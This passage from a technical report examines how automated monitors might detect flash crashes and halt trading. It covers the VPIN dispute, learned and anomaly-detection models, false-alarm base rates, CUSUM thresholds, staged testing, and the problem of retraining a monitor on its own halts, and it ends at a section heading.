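If α is 0.4, μ is 50 orders a minute and ε is 40, PIN is 20/100, or 0.2. Nobody can observe these rates directly, but uninformed buy and sell orders roughly cancel out, so the average gap between buying and selling approximates αμ. Total volume approximates αμ + 2ε. VPIN uses these two quantities in place of the unobservable rates.

To calculate it, the monitor first cuts the stream of trades into "buckets" of equal volume. It then measures the gap between buying and selling in each bucket, adds up the gaps and divides by the total volume:

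VPIN = (|S₁ − B₁| + |S₂ − B₂| + … + |Sₙ − Bₙ|) / (n × V)

Here B and S are the buying and selling volume in each bucket, V is the size of a bucket and n is the number of buckets. For example, three buckets of 10,000 shares with buying volumes of 5,500, 7,000 and 9,000 have selling volumes of 4,500, 3,000 and 1,000. The gaps are 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000, so VPIN is 13,000/30,000, or 0.43. If the next bucket has equal buying and selling volume, it replaces the first one and VPIN drops to 12,000/30,000, or 0.40. Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, heavy buying raises VPIN as much as equally heavy selling.

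Easley and colleagues set the bucket at one-fiftieth of an average day's volume and used 50 buckets, so VPIN covers about a day of normal trading. When trading is heavy, the buckets fill faster and VPIN updates more often. On 6 May 2010 it updated 137 times, compared with 50 on an average day.

The difficult step is deciding which trades were buys. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so "buying volume" means trades in which the buyer was the one pressing to trade, and public data often don't record this. Easley and colleagues argue that classifying trades one by one is hopeless in fast markets. Their method, bulk volume classification, infers the split from the price change over each minute:

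buying volume = total volume × Z(price change / σ)

Z is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the typical size of a one-minute price change. If the price doesn't move, half of the minute's volume counts as buying. If it rises by one σ, 84% does, and if it falls by two σ, only about 2% does.

Raw VPIN values differ from one market to another, so users convert each reading into a percentile of past readings. For the E-Mini, the average reading was about 0.23, and a reading of 0.45 was at the 99th percentile.

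### What its designers claimed for 2010

The strongest claims about VPIN concern the flash crash. Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, quote the timeline from the designers' first paper (2011). In that timeline, VPIN had passed its 90th percentile by 11:55 a.m. on 6 May and its 95th by 1:08 p.m. By 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the large sale began, it had reached its highest level in the history of the contract. The 2012 paper also reports that VPIN passed the 90th percentile at least two hours before the crash.

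The 2012 paper also discusses the Fukushima nuclear accident. On 14 March 2011 VPIN had reached its 97th percentile by 3 p.m., and that night the E-Mini lost about 2.5% in light trading. This suggests that the indicator can rise without heavy volume, although the accident was already under way and traders had reason to be cautious without the indicator.

Easley and colleagues proposed that regulators and exchanges use VPIN to halt or slow trading before a crash. López de Prado, who ran high-frequency futures trading at the hedge fund firm Tudor at the time, told the press that VPIN would work much better than a circuit breaker, which "stops the infection after the infection is already widespread". Andersen and Bondarenko's *VPIN under Ideal Trade Classification* collects these quotations. The designers had a financial interest in VPIN, since it was a Tudor trademark and, as the 2012 paper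 discloses, they had applied for a patent.

They also recommended VPIN to market makers as a tool for managing risk, which complicates its use as a trigger. Krieger (2013), in *Supercomputers could generate warnings for stock crashes*, reports that one researcher, John Wu of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, thought traders were unlikely to exploit the signal because it doesn't tell them whether to buy or sell. But a market maker who only wants to know when to withdraw doesn't need to know which way the price will move.

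### What the Berkeley laboratory tested

Wu's own group ran the largest test of VPIN, reported in *A Big Data Approach to Analyzing Market Volatility* (Wu, Bethel and colleagues, 2013). The group used about 3 billion trades in 94 futures contracts, from January 2007 to July 2012. It tried 16,000 combinations of six settings, including the number of buckets per day and the percentile that counts as an alarm. The work began in 2011 at the suggestion of a CFTC commissioner, according to *Testing VPIN on Big Data* (Wu, Bethel and colleagues).

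After each alarm, the program measured the largest price move between any two trades within a set window, which lasted from a tenth of a day to a full day. This measure captures crashes that reverse. From 2:32 to 4:15 p.m. on 6 May 2010, for example, the index fell more than 6% but recovered to finish only 0.5% below where it started. An alarm counted as a false positive if the move after it was no larger than the average for 10,000 randomly chosen windows.

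With the best settings, about 7% of alarms were false. The median across all settings was about 20%, and 70 combinations produced more false alarms than true ones. The alarm threshold mattered most. The best settings put it at the 99th percentile, while the lowest rate with the threshold at the 90th was 27%. Song, Wu and Simon, also at the laboratory, confirm that the settings strongly affect the false-positive rate.

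These figures are weaker support for using VPIN to trigger halts than they appear. An alarm counted as true if prices then moved more than average, which falls far short of a disorderly market. The test also did not count the crashes VPIN missed. The researchers chose the best settings on the same data they used to score them, so the 7% is probably optimistic for new data.

At the 99th percentile, VPIN raised alarms for the E-Mini on 28 days. One was the day of the flash crash, but 16 were in October 2008, at the height of the financial crisis. A halt tied to VPIN would have stopped trading in the contract on most trading days that month, when investors had good reason to trade and the crisis justified lower prices.

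The timing was also less precise than a halt requires. The group tried five ways of setting a price for each small block of trades, and the resulting alarms usually began within two hours of one another, often within minutes, but some were much further apart. A two-hour difference would matter little in a daily risk report, but a halt has to be triggered at a particular moment.

A single processor core could work through five and a half years of trades in one contract in about 1.5 seconds, so computing speed was not an obstacle.

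### The dispute over VPIN

Andersen and Bondarenko rebuilt VPIN from data on S&P 500 futures and disagreed with its designers on almost everything. In the abstract of their main critique, *VPIN and the flash crash* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2014), they state that VPIN reached its all-time high after the crash, not before it.

In their data, VPIN calculated by the 2012 method was just below its 95th percentile at 2:30 p.m. on 6 May. It had been higher on 49 earlier days, about 8% of the sample before the crash. The 2011 version, which counts each minute's volume as all buying or all selling, did somewhat better, but it had still been higher on 26 earlier days.

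They also object to using percentiles. With 50 readings a day, a reading in the top 1% would occur every second day if the high readings were evenly spread. In practice the high readings cluster, so the useful number is the share of days on which VPIN passes a given level at least once.

| Percentile of all readings | Share of days on which VPIN passes it |
|---|---|
| 90th | 16.2% |
| 95th | 8.4% |
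| 99th | 3.1% |

In another 2011 article, the designers gave as an example a rule that halts the market when VPIN passes its 90th percentile. By this count, the rule would have triggered a halt on about one day in six.

The most damaging objection to VPIN is that it mostly repeats information already in volume and volatility. Under bulk classification, a minute in which the price falls by two standard deviations counts as 98% selling, even if the real trades were balanced. Large price moves therefore raise VPIN. Volatile markets tend to stay volatile, so large moves tend to follow a high reading whether or not anyone informed was trading. When Andersen and Bondarenko controlled for current volume and volatility, VPIN added nothing to the forecast.

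A simple comparison with the Berkeley result replaced VPIN with realised volatility, a measure of how much prices have just moved. Whenever realised volatility was above its own 95th percentile, later volatility in S&P 500 futures was above average, so there were no false positives. This test covered one market over daily periods, whereas the Berkeley test covered 94 contracts, some of them probably harder to predict. But the result from S&P 500 futures shows that it is easy to score well when the target is above-average volatility.

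Classifying trades as buys or sells matters for the same reason. On S&P 500 futures, the one-minute bulk method assigned 8.3% of volume to the wrong side. The tick rule, which counts a trade as a buy if its price is above the previous one, got 2.3% wrong when applied trade by trade. The bulk method's errors also grew when markets were volatile, which is when a halt monitor needs accuracy. With correctly classified trades, VPIN did the opposite of what its designers described in their account of 2010. There is a hint of this in the 2012 paper, where VPIN with trade-by-trade classification rose before the crash but fell to unusually low levels straight after it. Easley and colleagues attributed this to misclassified trades.

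VPIN's designers, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, reject Andersen and Bondarenko's critique in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), arguing that independent research and the critics' own results refute it. They accuse the critics of attacking a method that the designers do not recommend, and an analysis and conclusions that were never theirs. On the timing, they answer that isolated higher readings earlier are irrelevant because VPIN had stayed above its 99th percentile for more than an hour before the crash. They also question whether perfect classification is the right goal, since an informed trader can post a limit order and wait for someone else to trade against it.

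That last point has some merit, but the complaint about methodology is weak, because Andersen and Bondarenko tested the 2012 method as well as the older one. The independence of the Berkeley work is also questionable, since López de Prado was a research affiliate of the laboratory, and Wu and colleagues write that they could not have started or finished the study without his help. More importantly, their study never compared VPIN with a plain measure of volatility. Until someone shows that VPIN beats such a measure, an exchange that wants an early trigger could publish a volatility threshold instead, and traders could calculate the volatility themselves.

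### Training a model on past halts

A learned monitor can combine many signals, whereas VPIN uses only one. The most direct way to build such a monitor is supervised learning, in which developers train a model to tell apart examples they have already labelled, such as "halt followed" and "no halt".

Kemler and colleagues compared the ten minutes before each Paris halt with the same ten minutes on ordinary days. They calculated seven measures for each of three groups of traders, which gave the model 21 inputs. The measures include the number of changed orders, the share of limit orders cancelled, the ratio of buy to sell orders and the number of trades.

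The researchers trained a recurrent neural network and a random forest. The recurrent neural network processes data in sequence and carries information forward from one step to the next. The random forest combines the votes of 500 decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the data.

| | Recurrent neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Halts detected | 82.6% | 80% |
| Alarms that a halt followed | 65.5% | 80% |
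| Calm windows with a false alarm | 40% | 21.7% |
| All windows classified correctly | 70.8% | 79.2% |

(The 40% follows from the paper's other figures. The paper itself gives the network's false-positive rate as 20.83%, but that is a share of all windows, including those before halts.)

The order book clearly contains some information about coming halts, since guessing would get only about half of the windows right. But the published percentages are consistent with a test of only 48 windows, about half of which preceded a halt, so one more missed halt would lower the detection rate by about four percentage points. In live trading almost no window precedes a halt, so a much larger share of the alarms would be false.

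The scores also don't measure how much warning the models give. Each window runs up to the halt, so the clearest evidence may come in its last seconds, when the price is already close to the limit. A more useful test would end the window one, three or five minutes earlier and report how quickly the scores decline.

The halts of 2016 also came in clusters, especially around the Brexit vote in June. If some halts from that week were in the training data and others in the test data, the models may have learned to recognise the week. The paper doesn't describe splitting the data by date.

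The most serious problem is that Euronext's existing price limits determined which events were labelled as halts, so the models learned to predict when those limits would trigger. Such a model might fire a few minutes before the limits do, but it will also predict their needless halts, and it cannot learn from disorderly falls that did not trigger them. Of the 125 halts, 83 followed rising prices, which is unexpected for a crash monitor.

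Better labels would take more work. Developers could ask experts to mark the falls that did real harm, or they could define a harmful fall by its results, such as one that reverses within minutes after many investors have sold at the bottom. Either definition should be public, because it determines what the monitor is built to prevent.

### Learning what is normal

Anomaly detection does not need crash labels. Developers train a model only on ordinary trading, and the model then scores how far the current market departs from that pattern. One common design, the autoencoder, is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the reconstruction error serves as the alarm score.

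Unlike a simple threshold, the model can adjust for circumstances. Suppose a stock normally has 40,000 shares waiting near the current price at 10 a.m., with a standard deviation of 8,000. A morning with only 16,000 is three standard deviations below normal and looks alarming. But if the usual figure on volatile mornings is 22,000, with a standard deviation of 6,000, the same 16,000 is only one standard deviation low, and a model that takes volatility into account would not raise an alert.

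That adjustment can also hide a real danger. If the market becomes volatile because buyers are leaving, the model may classify the thin order book as normal for a volatile day. No formula can determine which conditions make an unusual reading acceptable, so the developers have to use their judgment.

Unusual trading is often harmless, too. According to Aldrich and colleagues, CME had its highest daily message traffic on record on 9 August 2011. Between 2:15 and 3:15 p.m. the price followed much the same path as on 6 May 2010, but without a crash. The sharpest burst of messages across the two afternoons came on 9 August, so a detector trained on message traffic would probably have raised a stronger alarm then than on the day of the crash. The Berkeley list shows that VPIN also passed its 99th percentile on 9 August.

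Anomaly detection is therefore better suited to showing staff what to investigate than to stopping trading by itself. Euronext already works roughly this way. Its algorithms send real-time alerts about unusual trading for people to investigate, while its automatic halts follow price limits.

### Reading the news

A price fall is more likely to result from a malfunction when there is no news behind it than when it follows a profit warning. A language model could help a monitor tell the two apart by reading headlines and company announcements as they arrive, linking them to particular stocks and estimating whether they explain the move. The monitor could then allow a larger fall before halting trading when the news explains it.

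A monitor that advises against a halt when news explains the price move fails if the news is false. On 22 November 2016, a fake press release claimed that Vinci, a French construction company, would restate its accounts and had fired its finance chief. The shares fell more than 18% before trading stopped. A language model that took the release at face value would have accepted it as the reason for the fall and advised against a halt, whereas the fixed price rule did not depend on the news.

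A crash that no new information explains is also difficult to judge. The crash of 6 May 2010 was one, but the European debt crisis had been in the headlines all day, and a model asked to explain the fall could easily have cited it. Models have little relevant training data on sudden crashes, and Danielsson and Uthemann warn that AI systems give confident advice even when they lack such data.

Old crashes are also an unfair test of a language model, because its training text probably includes accounts of how they ended. Testing the model only on events after its training cutoff avoids this problem but leaves very few crashes.

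### Why crashes make poor training data

All these methods have too few examples to learn from. Danielsson and Uthemann describe the same problem for financial crises in general. A typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. Crises share a few broad causes, such as heavy borrowing and a rush for safe assets, but each is unique in its details, and authorities usually learn which data mattered only once the crisis is under way. AI does better in routine supervision, where data are plentiful, the rules stay fixed long enough for AI to learn them, and mistakes do little harm.

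Flash crashes are more common than systemic crises, particularly in single stocks, so the shortage of examples is less severe. But market-wide examples are just as scarce. Between 1997 and 2020, the US market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on only five days, four of them in March 2020 and for the same broad reason.

The examples also differ too much to form one pattern. A large automated sale started the 2010 crash, while late share openings caused the trouble in August 2015. In March 2020 prices were responding to a pandemic, and in May 2022 a trader in London typed the wrong number. Training a model on the first three events would have provided little basis for predicting the fourth.

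Old data come from markets that worked differently. In 2010 sellers could still hit placeholder bids of a penny, which price bands now prevent. Traders also adapt when the rules change, so patterns from before a change may not hold after it. Danielsson and Uthemann apply this argument to regulation in general, and it also applies to introducing a new monitor. The monitor would also make its own future training data less useful, because once it halts a falling stock, nobody can find out whether the fall would have stopped anyway.

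Developers can reduce the shortage of labelled crashes by training the model to predict something common, such as how far the price will move in the next five minutes or how many buy orders will remain. Every minute of trading then supplies a labelled example. But a model that predicts ordinary minutes well may still fail in a crash.

They can also pool data from many securities, as the Berkeley group did with its 94 contracts. Pooling adds less information than the number of securities implies, because securities tend to fall together. For example, if thirty stocks halt on the morning after a referendum, the data contains thirty records of the same event.

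The third option is to simulate crashes. Aldrich and colleagues built an artificial market in which the probability of a flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up liquidity to slower investors who trade on a company's value. Such a simulation can produce thousands of crashes under today's rules, but a monitor trained on them learns the simulator's assumptions about how traders behave. Developers have little other data on crashes that start among autonomous AI agents, because firms have barely begun to let such agents trade.

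## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the monitor

A trained monitor produces a score, and its designers must choose the score at which trading stops. A low threshold catches more crashes but also halts more markets that would have stayed orderly. Because crashes are rare, most halts can be false alarms even if the monitor is very accurate.

### Why most alarms are false

The numbers in this example are invented. An exchange watches 500 stocks for a year of 252 trading days, or 98,280 trading minutes. Its monitor decides once a minute whether to halt each stock, which makes about 49 million decisions a year. In 200 of those decisions, the stock is starting a disorderly fall that a halt ought to stop. The monitor catches 90% of these falls and halts trading by mistake in 0.01% of the other decisions.

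That gives 180 correct halts and about 4,900 false ones. Fewer than 4 in 100 halts are correct, even though the monitor is correct in 99.99% of all minutes.

The share of alarms that are correct is known as precision. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula:

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here p is the share of minutes in which an event begins, TPR is the share of events the monitor catches, and FPR is the share of ordinary minutes in which it fires. In the example p is about 4 in a million. Catching every event instead of 90% of them would raise precision only from 3.5% to 3.9%, so improving precision requires reducing false alarms. For half of the halts to be justified, the monitor could make no more than 180 false halts a year. That is one in about 273,000 minutes, or 0.00037%, which is 27 times lower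 than the error rate assumed above.

Intrusion detection in computer security has the same problem, because attacks are a tiny share of network traffic. Stefan Axelsson described it in 2000 as the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of about one in a hundred, and only a few reached one in a thousand. At one in a thousand, the invented exchange would have about 49,000 false halts a year. The random forest that Kemler and colleagues trained on Paris data gave a false alarm in 21.7% of calm ten-minute windows. Across 500 stocks, that would be more than a million false alarms a year.

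In 2025, US price bands triggered about 0.4 trading pauses a day across roughly 1,012 large company stocks, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee. The invented monitor would halt trading about 20 times a day across half as many stocks, which is roughly a hundred times as often per stock.

The example overstates the number of false halts, because false alarms tend to come in runs and a single halt can cover a whole run. If each run lasted five minutes, there would be about 980 false halts, and 15% of all halts would be justified. But the runs would also cluster on turbulent days, when investors most need to trade.

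A badly designed test can hide this. If the same monitor were tested on equal numbers of events and ordinary minutes, 99.99% of its alarms would be correct. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision alongside recall (the share of events caught), but warns that both can mislead when the test data contain too many events. It also recommends reporting false alarms relative to the number of ordinary cases. For a halt, the clearest figure is the expected number of false halts per year.

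### Weighing a false halt against a missed crash

A monitor that is usually wrong can still be worth having if a crash costs far more than a needless halt. Let C_false be the cost of a false halt, C_miss the loss from a crash that the monitor misses, and q the probability that a crash has begun. Halting costs (1 − q) × C_false on average, while letting trading continue costs q × C_miss. Halting is therefore cheaper when

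q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed crash costs 50 times as much as a false halt, a halt is worthwhile when the probability of a crash is above 1/51, or about 2%. In the hypothetical monitor, 3.5% of halts are justified, which is above this threshold. If one false halt costs 1 unit, the monitor's 180 correct halts save 9,000 units and its false halts cost about 4,900.

However, the rule applies only if a halt prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a fraction r of the loss, r × C_miss replaces C_miss in the formula. With r at one-fifth, the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%. The 180 correct halts then save only 1,800, far less than the false halts cost. This monitor breaks even only if a halt prevents about 55% of the loss, and no threshold justifies halts that make crashes worse. Whether to use the monitor therefore depends as much on how well halts work as on how well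 the model detects crashes.

The ratio of 50 is a guess too. At a ratio of 10 the threshold is 9%, and at 200 it is 0.5%. The cost of a false halt also varies with the day and the number of stocks affected. It probably rises with repetition, because traders who have seen many needless halts will take less notice of the next one. Designers should therefore check whether their decision changes across a plausible range of costs.

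The rule also needs a calibrated score, meaning that when the monitor gives a probability of 2%, crashes follow about 2% of the time. This takes a lot of data to check. If a perfectly calibrated monitor gave 1,000 independent readings of 2%, 20 crashes would follow on average, but anything from about 12 to 28 would be unsurprising, so that many readings could not distinguish a true crash rate of 2% from one of 1.5%.

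### Waiting for more evidence

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting, at the cost of firing later. The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, shows this trade clearly. It dates from 1954 and keeps a running total:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is the latest reading and μ is its normal average. The allowance k, usually half the change the designers want to detect, keeps ordinary noise from accumulating. The detector raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold h. The total cannot fall below zero, so a calm morning does not delay an alarm in the afternoon.

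Suppose each reading is the shortfall in waiting buy orders, in standard deviations from normal, with μ at 0 and k at 0.5. If the total starts at 0, readings of 0.2, 1.5 and 2.0 bring it to 0, 1.0 and 2.5 in turn. With h at 5, the detector would not fire without more high readings.

The next table applies a standard approximation to the invented exchange. It assumes one reading a minute, independent and normally distributed noise, and a lasting shortfall of one standard deviation once trouble begins.

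| Threshold h | Average delay before the alarm | Average time between false alarms in one stock | False alarms a year in 500 stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 minutes | 2.4 trading days | 52,000 |
| 8 | 16 minutes | 49 trading days | 2,600 |
| 11 | 22 minutes | 985 trading days | 130 |

Each one-point increase in the threshold adds two minutes of delay and removes almost two-thirds of the false alarms, which is worthwhile if trouble builds slowly. On 6 May 2010, though, only about 13 minutes passed between the start of the large sale and the pause in futures trading, so a detector with a 22-minute delay would have helped only if it had picked up the earlier loss of buyers. Larger changes trigger an alarm sooner. Even with h at 11, a shortfall of three standard deviations would trigger one in about five minutes. Real order books produce extreme readings more often than a normal distribution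 would, and one bad minute tends to follow another, so a live detector would produce more false alarms than the table shows.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Early Detection of Latent Microstructure Regimes in Limit Order Books*, compared CUSUM with their own detector on a simulated order book. Each period of stress in the simulation follows a hidden build-up of about 20 time steps. Their detector takes the highest of four warning signals, including falling depth, and fires only if that signal is above a threshold and still rising.

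| | CUSUM | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Average warning before stress | 2.1 steps | 18.6 steps |
| Reported precision | 43% | 100% |
| Stress events caught early | 72% | 54% |

The new detector gave earlier warning but missed more events. It caught 98% of events with a long build-up and a strong signal, but only 3% of events with a short build-up and a weak signal. Such a monitor would therefore be least useful in the fastest crashes.

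The perfect precision is doubtful. The paper also reports an average of 8.3 alarms per simulated run, of which only 4.5 matched a stress event, and describes the rest as false alarms that a "precision filter" suppressed. Precision before filtering was therefore about 54%. The reported coverage also conflicts with these counts. With the stated settings, each run should contain about 37 stress events, so catching 54% of them early would take about 20 correct alarms rather than 4.5.

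Designers can also require a warning to persist before it triggers a halt. The 15-second Limit State in the US price bands works this way. The LULD Plan Operating Committee counted 97,195 Limit States in US stocks in 2025, of which only 10,763 (11.1%) led to trading pauses. In the other cases, traders cleared the quote before the 15 seconds ran out. Waiting does little harm with a price band, because the band blocks trades at worse prices in the meantime. With a learned trigger and no band, the stock would keep falling during the wait.

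A persistence requirement prevents fewer false halts when whatever caused the first false alarm is still there a minute later, as it often is. If the invented monitor's mistakes were independent, requiring two bad minutes in a row would reduce its 4,900 false halts a year to about one every two years. But if half of the mistakes persisted into the second minute, about half of the false halts would remain.

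Setting a lower threshold for ending an alert than for starting one keeps the alert from repeatedly switching on and off. If an alert starts and ends at a probability of 2%, a score that wavers between 1.9% and 2.1% would switch it on and off every few minutes. If the alert starts at 2% but ends only when the score drops below 1%, it stays on until conditions have clearly improved. A minimum time between alarms has a similar effect, but it can also block a necessary alarm.

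### Five tests, from recorded data to live halts

The cheapest test is replay, in which developers feed the monitor recorded market data in the order it arrived. Replay shows when and how often the monitor would have raised alarms, and whether the software can keep up with the data. The data must include the original delays and gaps, since a clean record assembled afterwards gives the monitor information it would not have had at the time. At each point in the replay, averages and thresholds must also be calculated only from earlier data.

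Replay cannot show what a halt would have done, because the recorded traders do not react. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026), a study of software that splits up large orders, notes that the other orders in a historical replay don't respond to the system under test. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) uses a replay that ignores the market's reaction to the tested algorithm. The paper considers this a mild assumption when the algorithm accounts for 4.5% of trading but a strained one at 6.9%. A halt stops all trading, so the recorded data after the first alarm in an episode no longer describe the market the monitor would have faced.

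An interactive simulator lets the artificial traders respond, but developers have to check that they respond realistically. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) describes a popular model in which a large order moves the price while it executes but has no effect on the order book afterwards. A monitor tested on that model could appear to calm the market only because the model leaves out these later effects.

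The second test checks whether the monitor detects crises that developers have held out of its training data. They remove whole episodes rather than random minutes. For example, a monitor trained on data up to 2019 could be tested on data from March 2020. The result gives little evidence of how the monitor would handle a crisis with a new cause.

The small number of crises severely limits this test. Catching five crises out of five is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate of only 55%. To show a rate of at least 90%, a monitor must catch 29 out of 29 independent events, or 45 out of 46 if it misses one. Individual stocks have enough sudden falls for such a test, but whole markets do not. Hiremath and Hiremath tested their detector on a week of bitcoin trading with five stress events and caught four, with an average warning of 38 seconds. That result is consistent with a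 true rate as low as 34%, and the paper presents it as preliminary. If developers adjust the model after seeing the result, those crises become training data and can't be used to test it again.

The third test is to inject faults, so that developers know the cause of each one. They can add a sudden wave of selling to the data, or delay one feed while the others continue. In *EvoMarket*, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a market simulator and injected a price jump that imitates an aggressive buyer or seller sweeping through the order book. They ran upward and downward jumps ten times each and compared the results with the same simulated market without a jump. Injecting a jump is a good way to measure how quickly a monitor reacts to a known shock. But the simulator steered prices after the jump towards noisy targets the researchers had set, so the test does not show how traders would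 respond to a real jump.

Data faults deserve as much attention as market faults. The detector missed only one bitcoin event. An interruption in the data feed had just reset part of the model, and the minimum time between alarms then blocked a late warning. Hiremath and Hiremath also attribute the miss to the order book, which was already thin when the session began, so the detector did not register a further decline.

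In shadow mode, which comes fourth, the monitor runs on live data and records its alarms without halting anything. This is the best opportunity to count false alarms, because trading continues and the outcome is visible. It also tests the monitor against current traders and real data feeds. However, existing price bands may still pause a stock after an alarm, which hides some outcomes.

A short trial in shadow mode can look more convincing than it is. In theory, monitoring 500 stocks for just over four days without a false alarm would be enough to show an error rate below one in 273,000 minutes. But those days might all be calm, and false alarms could start as soon as the market becomes volatile. At 200 events a year, about seven weeks would supply 29 events, though half of them could fall on the same afternoon. A full year is a more reasonable minimum, but even that may not include a market-wide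 crash. Shadow mode also can't show how traders will behave once they know that an alarm stops trading.

The fifth test gives the monitor limited authority. It might halt a small group of stocks for a short time, or propose halts that a person must approve. This is the first test in which an exchange can observe how traders respond to the monitor's halts and begin to measure r, the share of the loss that a halt prevents. The results may not carry over to a halt in hundreds of stocks at once, since traders can still sell something else when only a few stocks are halted.

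### What nobody sees after a halt

Once a monitor with real authority halts a stock, nobody can observe what would have happened if trading had continued. Suppose a stock falls 4%, the monitor halts it, and it reopens 3% higher. The halt may have stopped a crash, or the price may have been about to recover anyway. If the stock reopens lower instead, the halt may have failed, or bad news may have justified the fall. The exchange can count halts, but it cannot directly count the false ones. (A simulation can, because researchers can run the same market again without the halt.)

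Studies of fixed-rule halts show how easily this misleads. In *Short-term Market Reaction after Trading Halts in Chinese Stock Market*, Xu, Zhang and Liu (2013) examined 640 halts in Shanghai between 2009 and 2011. After halts in falling stocks, 63.4% of prices reversed within a minute of reopening and 89.5% within two minutes, which they took as a sign that halts help the market find the right price. But they had no comparison group, and roughly half of the stocks would have risen in the first minute by chance. Most of the 640 halts were routine one-day suspensions for shareholders' meetings, and only 24 followed abnormal price movements.

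Simply comparing halted and unhalted stocks can get even the direction of a halt's effect wrong. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, studied the 500 largest companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2014 to 2021. Paused stocks were more volatile afterwards than other stocks, but the news that caused the pause had also made them volatile. To separate the effect of the pause from that of the news, Kasahara and Yamada used the fact that Tokyo sets its limits in yen, not as a percentage. If the limit were 20 yen, for example, a stock at 700 yen would pause after a 2.9% move and a stock at 990 yen after a 2.0% move. That difference has little to do with either company's condition, so it works somewhat like assigning pauses at random. On this comparison, a pause reduced volatility over the next half-hour by about 31%.

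The estimate covers only marginal cases, in which the exact distance to the limit decided whether the stock paused. A stock in a severe crash would have paused under either limit, so it barely affects the estimate. Most of the pauses also happened at the morning opening. The benefit was smaller under the conditions in which an AI monitor would matter most, when volatile stocks had recently fallen and especially when the whole market was down.

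Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, reached the opposite conclusion for the United States. They matched 1,513 Nasdaq pauses from 2010 to 2014 with similar price moves from before the pauses existed. Pauses helped traders find a new price, but afterwards volatility rose and the gap between bids and offers widened. Kasahara and Yamada object that the market may have changed between the two periods in ways the matching missed. The objection is fair, but the pauses also differed, since a US pause lasts at least five minutes while a Tokyo pause ends as soon as new orders bring the price back within the limit.

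Because of this disagreement, designers cannot simply take the cost rule's r from the literature. Even its sign is uncertain, since a halt that raises volatility may add to the loss. The design of the pause probably affects r as much as the quality of the alarm does.

### When the monitor retrains on its own halts

Missing outcomes become more harmful when developers retrain the model. They have to label each past alarm as a crash or as ordinary trading, but they don't know whether a halted stock would have crashed. If they label every halt as a crash, the invented monitor's first year adds 5,094 "crashes" to the training data, of which only 180 are real. The next version learns to associate the patterns behind the false halts with crashes, and halts those markets with more confidence. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this kind of feedback loop self-fulfilling.

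Labelling by what happened afterwards can cause the opposite error. If a halt stops a crash and the stock then trades calmly, the record shows a warning with no crash after it. This creates a self-negating loop, in which a model trained on that record learns to ignore warnings that worked.

*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes earlier research in which a model's false-positive rate rose after it trained on data that its own predictions had influenced. The problem can also occur without visible instability. *Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that repeated retraining can settle on a model that best fits the data it has itself produced, after which further retraining changes nothing. An exchange could mistake this stability for proof that the monitor is right, when the monitor has only been fitted to the results of its own past decisions.

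### Partial remedies

The most direct remedy is for the exchange to choose 5% of alarms at random and let trading continue, with the ordinary price bands still in force. In the invented example, that would leave about 255 alarms a year without a halt, of which about 9 would be real crashes. The exchange could then estimate that between about 2% and 7% of all alarms are justified, which is barely precise enough to compare with the 2% threshold. It could also estimate r by comparing losses in halted and unhalted stocks, but with only 9 real crashes the estimate would be rough.

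One objection is that investors in those 9 stocks would lose money for the sake of an experiment. A regulator might accept random choices only when the score is close to the threshold, where the case for halting is weakest. Varying the threshold slightly at random, by stock and by day, would give similar information, but as in Tokyo, it would measure the effect only in marginal cases.

Orders that arrive during a pause also provide some evidence. The Tokyo and Nasdaq exchanges keep accepting orders while trading is paused, so they can calculate the price at which the waiting orders would match. In Tokyo, about 14% of the initial price move had reversed by the time trading resumed. But Kasahara and Yamada found signs that some traders hold back their orders until shortly before the restart, so the early matching prices are a poor guide to the prices that continuous trading would have produced.

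Models can also estimate the missing path. *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* (2026) starts from an observed order queue that a large trader has affected and simulates many ways the queue might have developed without that trader. In the paper's example, the trader accounts for 10% of normal limit-order flow. A halt is a much larger intervention, so estimates of its effect would depend more heavily on the model. Zhong and colleagues account for this in their simulator by adding more random error to the target prices as the intervention gets larger.

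The simplest precaution when retraining is to label halted cases "outcome unknown" and leave them out of both the crash and no-crash examples. Developers can train on data from shadow mode and from alarms that by chance did not lead to a halt. This gives them fewer crashes to learn from, but the labels record what happened without a halt. They should also keep the original model running in shadow mode to check whether each new version raises alarms more often under the same conditions.

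### Deciding whether the monitor passes

The exchange should set the pass marks before the tests begin, or its developers will be tempted to choose marks that the monitor has already met. The following table gives pass marks for the invented exchange, based on a target of half of all halts being justified. An exchange with different costs would need different numbers.

| Test | Pass mark | What remains unknown |
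|---|---|---|
| Replay | No more than one false alarm in 273,000 stock-minutes, with the original data delays | How traders would have reacted to a halt |
| Held-out crises | At least 29 of 29 independent events caught, or 45 of 46, early enough for a halt to help | Whether the monitor would detect a crisis with a new cause |
| Injected faults | Known shocks detected within the agreed delay, and a clear warning to staff whenever data are late or missing | Whether real crashes resemble the injected ones |
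| Shadow mode | A full year that includes turbulent days, with fewer false alarms than a published volatility rule that catches as many events | How traders behave once an alarm stops trading |
| Limited authority | Smaller losses in halted stocks than in randomly chosen unhalted ones, by enough to cover the cost of false halts | What happens when the monitor halts hundreds of stocks together |

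## Choosing what to stop and how to restart

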